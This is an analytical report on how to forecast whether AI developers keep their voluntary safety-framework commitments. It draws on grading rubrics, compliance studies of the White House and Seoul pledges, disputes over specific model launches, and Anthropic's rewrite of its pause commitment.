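# Predicting whether an AI developer will keep its safety commitments

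## What would a grader have to predict, and which signs have been proposed?

A safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A few jurisdictions have started to write parts of the practice into law, but most of it is still voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

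A framework consists of commitments, which are public statements that the developer will do, or refrain from doing, something specified for safety. Some apply to every release, such as a promise to publish test results. Commitments aimed at catastrophic risks are mostly conditional, and are called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave their usual form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to do this. The "if" condition is the trigger (other writers say "tripwire" or "capability threshold").

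In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he describes has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, but would have something like a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot manage this should neither release the model nor keep it.

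Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly give the model easier tests, such as questions about biology. If the model does poorly, they argue that it is still far from the trigger. In practice, then, deciding whether a model has reached a trigger depends on a test score and on how someone, usually an employee of the developer, interprets it.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", which would allow it to continue without pausing.

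An escape clause lets a developer relax a commitment, typically when a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards. Karnofsky suggested such clauses for early voluntary frameworks so that careful developers would not lose the race to careless ones. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's escape clause, which was in a footnote, made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding until Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

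### Why a grade for the text is not enough

Karnofsky claims only that his example would reduce risk if a developer specified it well and then adhered to it. Adherence means doing what the commitment says once it falls due, so a grader cannot establish it by reading the text.

An example with invented numbers shows how much adherence matters. Suppose framework A would remove 80% of some risk if its developer followed it, and framework B would remove 50%. If the chance of adherence is 40% for A and 90% for B, and a framework nobody follows removes none of the risk, then A removes 32% of the risk in expectation and B removes 45%. A grader who read only the documents would have wrongly ranked A above B.

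The most detailed grading of real frameworks assesses only the documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers warn that because they took each text at face value, they may overrate a developer with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one that does more in private than it writes down. They mention xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the document that reports a model's test results) despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

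To forecast whether a developer will keep a commitment, a grader would naturally start with a base rate, the share of comparable commitments that developers have kept. The grader would then adjust that estimate using signs, which are features an outsider can observe before the commitment falls due.

### The GovAI rubric

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a systematic list of such signs in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, September 2024). The rubric proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make them concrete. Two of the criteria concern effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risk acceptable "if adhered to", and three concern adherence.

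Feasibility is the adherence criterion for whether the company is able to keep its commitment. The grader considers the commitment's difficulty and the company's competence and resources. Difficulty depends on whether the necessary science and technology exist or will exist in time, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. Competence is the knowledge, skills and experience of the people who must do the work. Resources are time, money and talent, plus political capital if the plan depends on favourable treatment by a regulator.

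For compliance, Alaga and colleagues want a clear owner for each part of the framework and incentives for the staff who carry it out, including recognition for following it and discipline for ignoring it. They also want monitoring, such as drills and protected whistleblowing, and oversight, ideally by people who don't implement the framework. Empowerment depends on whether the implementers can get what they need without excessive bureaucracy, and whether they have enough autonomy to resist pressure from, for example, the product team.

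The last two criteria, transparency and external scrutiny, fall under assurance, which concerns what third parties can vouch for. Transparency requires commitments that are clear, accompanied by reasons, and comprehensive enough for an outsider to implement the framework independently. External scrutiny means that independent experts review the framework's design and third parties regularly audit its implementation.

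The indicators are sensible, and Alaga and colleagues argue for each one, but they did not check whether developers with better grades went on to keep more of their commitments. They could hardly have done so in 2024, when only four companies had published a framework, and the paper's sample grades are for five hypothetical companies. They concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that they have not weighted them, so a D for compliance does not correspond to any particular probability that a developer will keep its commitments.

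An outside grader also can't see much of what the adherence part covers. Companies don't usually publish whether the safety team has enough staff, or whether anyone's bonus depends on following the framework. Alaga and colleagues recognise this, and expect audits, with confidential documents and interviews, to be particularly useful for judging feasibility, compliance and empowerment.

Another gap is that none of the nine adherence indicators deals directly with what a company's chief executive and board stand to gain. These leaders usually decide whether to release a model before its safeguards are ready, or to rewrite the rule. The compliance criterion instead fits a company that means to keep its word and has to get its staff to follow the policy, even those who find it inconvenient.

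### Six signs visible from outside

Six signs come up most often in discussions of whether developers will keep their commitments. The table lists each one next to the most similar item in the rubric.

| Sign | What a grader looks at beforehand | Nearest indicators in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | Revenue, time or market position the developer would give up | Difficulty, resources |
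| Specificity of triggers | Whether two readers of the same test results would agree that the commitment is due | Clarity, comprehensiveness |
| Independence of governance | Whether someone with no stake in the launch can block it | Oversight, autonomy |
| Past record | Whether the developer kept earlier commitments | Competence, in part |
| External verification | Whether outsiders check the tests and the safeguards | Expert review, implementation audits |
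| Legal force | Whether breaking the commitment carries a legal penalty | None |

The cost of keeping a commitment depends on more than how hard the safeguard is to build. Waiting for even an easy safeguard can be ruinous if a rival releases its model in the meantime. Cost can also discourage a developer from admitting that a commitment is due. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself gave this as a reason for rewriting its framework: reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare the threshold reached.

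Alaga and colleagues put clarity under assurance because it helps outsiders judge the framework. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects a more basic criticism, that loosely defined thresholds may not work as triggers at all. His example is OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, on which observers could reasonably disagree. He also quotes the British government's advice that observers with the same information should be able to agree whether a model has met a threshold, which would give a grader a good test of specificity.

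On governance, the rubric covers only whether overseers are separate from implementers. Stelling and colleagues also assess the board, and gave OpenAI 90% on one criterion because a board committee oversees safety decisions and the board can reverse them. That score credits the board's formal power but doesn't measure whether the board would use it when a launch is at stake.

Companies' past records get surprisingly little attention. The rubric includes a track record of "performing similar activities", which is evidence of skill, but not whether the company kept its word when that was inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues deliberately leave out conduct because they grade only texts. Williams and Freund say that some people trust Anthropic's new commitments less after the 2026 change, but that is evidence of what observers now believe, and they may be wrong.

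Of the proposed signs, external verification has the widest support. It includes compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a developer followed its own framework. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky expected the long-run success of if-then commitments to depend on qualified outside auditors and supporting regulation.

His second condition, regulation, has no counterpart among the 21 indicators. Alaga and colleagues discuss regulators as future users of the grades, but do not treat the law as a reason a company might comply. Legal entrenchment means placing a commitment in a statute, contract or other binding instrument so that breaking it carries a penalty. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear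 what would count as a violation.

The six signs overlap. An auditor can check a precise trigger more easily than a vague one, and a court probably can too, so a developer that scores well on one sign will tend to score well on related ones. A grader who gave each sign full weight would count some of the same evidence twice.

### What counts as keeping a commitment

Alaga and colleagues define compliance by how likely a company is to comply, and leave open what a grader should write down afterwards. There are at least six possible entries:

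- Kept: the commitment fell due and the developer did what it had promised.
- Broken openly: the commitment fell due, the developer did something else, and outsiders can see both facts.
- Avoided by interpretation: the developer read the trigger or the safeguard in a way that let it proceed, and a fair-minded reader could have read the same words the other way.
- Revised away: the developer deleted or weakened the commitment before anything could test it.
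- Never triggered: the condition has not yet arisen and the text still stands.
- Impossible to tell from outside: the published evidence does not allow a choice among the other five.

Revisions to a safety framework are an ambiguous sign of whether a developer will keep its commitments. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. But a draft is not binding, and frameworks have to change as the science does. The GovAI rubric gives developers credit for continual revision, as part of robustness. The same edit could therefore raise a company's grade for effectiveness and be a warning sign about its adherence. Edits are not rare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example,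 took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening.

An invented case shows how much it matters which outcome a grader records. A developer promises that if a model scores above 50% on a test of help with biological weapons, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get past the safeguards and failed. Its next model scores 47% with one attempt at each question and 56% with ten. The commitment did not specify the number of attempts. The company publishes both figures, treats 47% as the result and releases the model the same day.

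Suppose four of this developer's earlier commitments have fallen due and it kept three, a record of 75%. A lenient grader reasons that the company ran its test, applied its rule and acted accordingly, and enters "kept", which raises the record to 80%. A second grader also accepts the 47% but enters "never triggered", which removes the case from the count and leaves the record at 75%. A third grader thinks the ten-attempt score is the right measure of what the model can do, and enters either "broken openly" or "avoided by interpretation", with avoidance counted as failure. The record then falls to 60%. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of adherence would therefore be judged right, untested or wrong depending on the grader.

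Small changes to the story would change the correct entry again. If the company had published only the 47%, outsiders would have had nothing to argue about, and the correct entry would be "impossible to tell", although most of them would probably have written "never triggered". If it had raised the threshold to 60% a week before the test, the old commitment would be "revised away" and the new one would look untouched. The grader can guard against these problems only by saving a dated copy of the commitment and writing down, before the test, which score will count and how each of the six entries will enter the record.

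## How often have AI developers kept their commitments so far?

AI companies have made two sets of promises large enough for a grader to count how many were kept. In 2023 they made eight commitments to the White House, and in Seoul in May 2024 they promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The White House commitments cover many kinds of action, and outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies disclose about them. The Seoul promise is much easier to check because it was for a specific document by a specific date.

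### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems like climate change and cancer.

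The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the record from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done the thing, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement, even after they had been turned into yes-or-no questions.

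The average score was 53.3% (54% in the paper's abstract) and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
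| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but the September group also had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Scores differed more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, than by signing date. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, the same as Palantir and Scale AI, which signed in September. This doesn't show that joining the Forum causes companies to keep their commitments, because its members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to document what they do.

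Scores varied even more between commitments than between groups of companies. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92.2%. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. Protecting model weights averaged 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper's results section also gives 22.9% for model weights, but that can't be right. With eleven companies at zero and none meeting all three indicators, the average could not exceed 21%.)

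A single commitment can also contain easy and hard parts. All sixteen companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to give the institute access to their models.

### What a low score means

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. For example, a company might not describe how it protects its model weights because the details could help someone steal them. Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies whose documents mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats, but at least one of the others probably had one too. Of the six possible entries for a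 commitment, a zero in this study could mean either "broken openly" or "impossible to tell from outside".

Other errors raised the scores, so the average is not a safe lower bound on performance either. Eight of the companies make no audio or image models but got full marks for labelling. Without those marks, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

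A year after the first companies signed the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's view that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting flaws, as promised, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

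All this evidence is old. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting data on 31 December 2024, before most of the current safety frameworks existed, and the models they looked at have since been replaced. A grader can use the study to estimate roughly how often large AI companies show that they have done what they promised, but it is of little use for predicting whether a developer will hold back a model in 2026.

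### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies originally agreed in Seoul to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, according to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul. Some may have joined only days before the Paris summit, since the UK government updated its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025 to add companies.

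By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, or 60% of the twenty signatories. The twelve include xAI, which published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February and a fuller version only in August, six months late (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). They also include NVIDIA, which was probably late as well, since an early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already includes xAI's draft but has NVIDIA among the companies yet to publish. Excluding these two leaves ten companies, half of the signatories, with a finished framework at about the time of the deadline.

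Six companies had published nothing by the time of METR's later version of the list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient grader might count both companies as having kept their commitment, which would raise the rate to 70%.

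Developers that were a few weeks past the deadline were much more likely to publish a safety framework than those that were a few months past it. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same number that December. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026. If a developer promised a document by a set date and a grader has not seen it a month or two later, the grader should put the chance of it ever appearing quite low.

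Besides publishing a document, the companies had agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. By this stricter standard, fewer kept the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline, found that only six (38%) had publicly fulfilled every component. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. METR's comparison also shows gaps, though less severe ones, since nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not.

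The 60% figure also makes the Seoul promise look more effective than it was, because it includes two companies that had published frameworks before they promised to write one. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, as Pistillo notes, and Anthropic published its own even earlier. Without them, the rate is ten out of eighteen, or 56%.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories (43%). A grader should therefore start with a higher estimate for Microsoft, which is a member, than for a small start-up. These groups are small, though, and even the overall rate is uncertain. Twelve successes out of twenty would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, even if the signatories were a random sample of developers, which they are not.

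### Tests and safeguards

The public record on the tests and safeguards that developers promise in their frameworks consists mostly of individual disputes. Gallagher describes several, using the Midas Project's tracker of policy changes and violations.

One case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods,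 an ability it says it has no robust way to test for. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI broke the commitment, but if the wording was ambiguous, the entry should be "avoided by interpretation".

The other case is about testing. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and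 Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Google may well have run every test it promised, but an outsider can't tell, so a grader who marked the commitment "broken" would be guessing.

These cases can't show how often developers keep their commitments, because nobody has counted the launches that went as promised. Watchdogs have little reason to write about a developer that ran its tests on time and had its safeguards ready, so a list of violations will make developers look worse than they are, by an unknown amount. The list would also miss any developer that skipped a test and kept quiet about it, and that omission makes developers look better.

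Asking the companies does not help much either. In a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic reported that it had substantially implemented its framework, meaning that most of the specific policies and safeguards in it were operational. The institute recorded the same status for Meta, and "in progress" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Nobody outside the companies verified these descriptions. A deeper obstacle, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that vague commitments in the frameworks make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them, however much it discloses.

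### Pledges to pause

The best recent evidence on pause commitments comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and its own survey, which five of the companies answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators however they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+.

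The grades are of limited use for estimating how often developers keep their commitments, because they mix what companies have promised with what they have done. The institute also says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its panel is not a neutral sample of opinion either. According to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models' weights for others to adapt.

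The index's grades are less useful than its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause even if their competitors don't. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing under conditions that depend on competitors. According to one reviewer, OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backslid too.

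Readers can check this finding against successive versions of the frameworks, so it depends less on the panel's sympathies than the grades do. How much each company weakened its pledge is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's change is clear from the text, but Google DeepMind's pledge was weak from the start because it allowed additional protocols as an alternative to pausing. Counting the frameworks that have a pause clause would miss such differences. In December 2025, for example, METR credited all four companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

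Only five of the nine companies in the index have published a framework, and four of those five have retreated on pausing. The fifth is xAI, whose thresholds the reviewers considered "effectively non-binding". It had already released a model that exceeded the honesty threshold in its own framework, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The four-in-five figure is a rate of revision, because these companies mostly changed the wording before outsiders could see whether they would pause. Their commitments should therefore be recorded as "revised away". A grader forecasting a pause commitment needs to estimate both the chance that the wording will survive until the trigger arrives and the chance that the developer will then obey it. The index provides some evidence about survival, from the companies under the most competitive pressure, but almost none about obedience.

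### Base rates by type of commitment

In the table, the figures from Wang and colleagues are for disclosed performance, and actual performance may have been better.

| Type of commitment | Evidence so far | Starting rate for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Of 20 Seoul signatories, 10 had a finished framework at about the deadline; METR counted 12 a month later, including xAI's draft | 50–60%, but lower (about 38%) if the document must contain everything promised |
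| Run a test | 2 of 16 White House signatories disclosed red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitment (Wang and colleagues); the Deep Think dispute | Too few checkable cases; 2 of 16 measures disclosure |
| Add a safeguard that applies to all models | Average scores of 17% for protecting weights and 84% for labelling, among the eight companies that make audio or images (Wang and colleagues) | No single rate; it depends on the safeguard |
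| Add a safeguard once a model reaches a trigger | Individual disputes such as GPT-5.3-Codex, with no count of launches that went as promised | Too few cases |
| Stop development or release | 4 of the 5 indexed developers with frameworks weakened or dropped their pledges (Future of Life Institute) | Too few cases for adherence; revision is common |

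## Do developers keep commitments that have become expensive?

Pausing is usually the most expensive thing a safety framework can require, and most developers with frameworks have weakened their promises to pause. The cost of a commitment is therefore a plausible sign of whether a developer will keep it. To use this sign, a grader has to estimate the cost from outside the company and check whether cost was the reason developers weakened their promises.

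### How to measure the cost

The cost of compliance is everything a developer gives up by keeping its promise. It includes spending on safeguards and tests, staff time, sales lost while a model's release is delayed, and customers who switch to a rival during the delay. A $1 billion cost could bankrupt a small company but have little effect on a large one, so the grader should divide the cost by the developer's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

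Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has a run rate of $36 billion, or $3 billion a month. It has promised not to release its next model until a certain safeguard works, and the safeguard is two months late. Assume that:

- the developer's existing models stay on sale during the delay;
- the new model would have added $600 million a month, and those two months of sales are lost for good;
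- extra staff and computing for the safeguard cost $100 million;
- customers who leave for a rival during the delay stay away for a year.

| | No customers leave | Customers worth 5% of revenue leave | Customers worth 15% of revenue leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Sales of the new model | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
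| Lost customers | $0 | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Total | $1.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Share of run rate | 3.6% | 8.6% | 18.6% |

The safeguard is the smallest item in every column. Once a rival is close, the largest is the loss of customers, and outsiders can't see the company's own estimate of that loss. The table overstates the loss of profit, because a company that sells less also spends less on computing. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be less than 0.003% of this developer's run rate.

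Staff costs are easier to check. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected one of its security standards to require roughly 5–10% of employees. If the developer in the example had 3,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, the standard would require 150 to 300 people and cost $75–150 million a year, or at most 0.4% of the developer's run rate.

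Breaking a commitment also harms a developer, for example through bad publicity, lost customers or staff resignations. A forecast should depend on how this harm compares with the harm from keeping the commitment. A developer may accept a two-month delay with little reluctance if releasing the model would be worse for business.

### Promises made before anyone knows the price

When a developer makes a conditional commitment, it often doesn't know what the safeguard will cost. For example, in version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic (2023) sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It described ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of danger. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3, and to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't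 meet the level a model required.

Anthropic had therefore promised to wait for ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet defined. It warned that the higher levels might need research breakthroughs. One example in its announcement of the policy was inspecting a model's internal workings to show that the model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, which nobody knew how to do.

Anthropic's estimates later changed a great deal. In May 2025 it still hadn't specified ASL-4, but wrote that it believed the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning. Nine months later, in its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the robust safeguards in the earlier policy might prove "outright impossible" without collective action. By contrast, it had expected ASL-3 to be difficult but put it in place in 2025 "at reasonable costs". An outside grader should use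 a wide range when estimating how hard safeguards will be to build, because even the company that has to build them can be this wrong.

The length of the delay and the distance to the nearest rival are just as hard to foresee. Revenue growth matters less. If the revenue of the developer in the example doubled and its new model's sales doubled too, waiting would cost twice as many dollars but the same share of revenue. That share rises when the safeguard takes longer than planned or a rival catches up.

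### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pause commitment has been the most prominent of its kind, and the company at first emphasized it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, Anthropic called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses. If none were adequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions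 only rarely, but they would have been very expensive, and the policy required them whatever the commercial consequences, unless the company used its escape clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
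| Security against theft by states | Minimum requirement at the highest AI research threshold | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks from misalignment are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for dangerous models | Kept |
| Yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Promised | Kept |
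| Public account of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment |
| Future safeguards | Standards to be met at each threshold | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's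 better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily a delay.

These are the situations in which a company loses least by waiting. A company with a large lead has nobody close enough to take its customers, and a company whose rivals are all careful gives up no more than they do. A company would lose the most by waiting when several rivals are close and at least one is careless, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation. This makes the new text easier to believe, but readers can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do in the case that worries people most.

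### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

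The announcement adds two reasons why a company that paused alone would find it hard to persuade others of the danger. First, Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation.

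Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real but think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, expected a pause to make the company look alarmist and to encourage its rivals. Nobody has tested either prediction. Both depend as much on politics as on AI, so readers who expect governments to respond to warnings will find Anthropic's argument much weaker.

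To show how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic's announcement also cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". This doesn't show that the minimum the company had promised was impossible. Version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one step lower, and Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy. SL5 is still relevant, because Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the highest AI research threshold might need more than ASL-4.

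For a grader, the most important feature of the argument is that any developer can say it would pause if the others did. The argument also becomes more persuasive as rivals get closer, which is when a developer would lose more by pausing. A developer that has publicly endorsed the argument has signaled that its burdensome commitments depend on what its competitors do, even if its framework doesn't yet include that condition.

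### Pressure on the test results

A commitment that would be hard to keep can distort a developer's decisions long before it requires a pause. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on course to be strong enough. Crossing one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to slow down or stop, potentially for years. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But he had an interest in defending both the rewrite and the company's decisions, and outsiders can't check how the pressure affected those decisions.

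Anthropic's log of policy changes shows how much room for judgement the company had in applying its threshold. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

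Anthropic probably didn't change the policy to avoid an imminent pause, although the timing looks bad. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from misalignment. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Karnofsky also said he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. The really demanding requirements were attached to higher thresholds, for models that could help states build weapons or dramatically speed up AI progress, and Anthropic changed the policy before it had declared either of them crossed.

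When a commitment is expensive, a grader has reason to doubt a developer's report that it was never triggered. A developer's report that a model is below the threshold is weaker evidence if admitting otherwise would lose it 15% of its revenue and nobody outside can repeat the test than if the admission would lose it nothing.

### Was a promise broken?

Critics of version 3.0 accuse Anthropic of going back on its word, while its defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision and always had an escape clause. The defenders are right on both points, but the escape clause was originally much narrower.

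In version 1.0, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the reasoning it later adopted. It said it would not take other companies' language models into account when deciding how dangerous its own were, because a catastrophic risk from their models would not make one from Anthropic's acceptable. The stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

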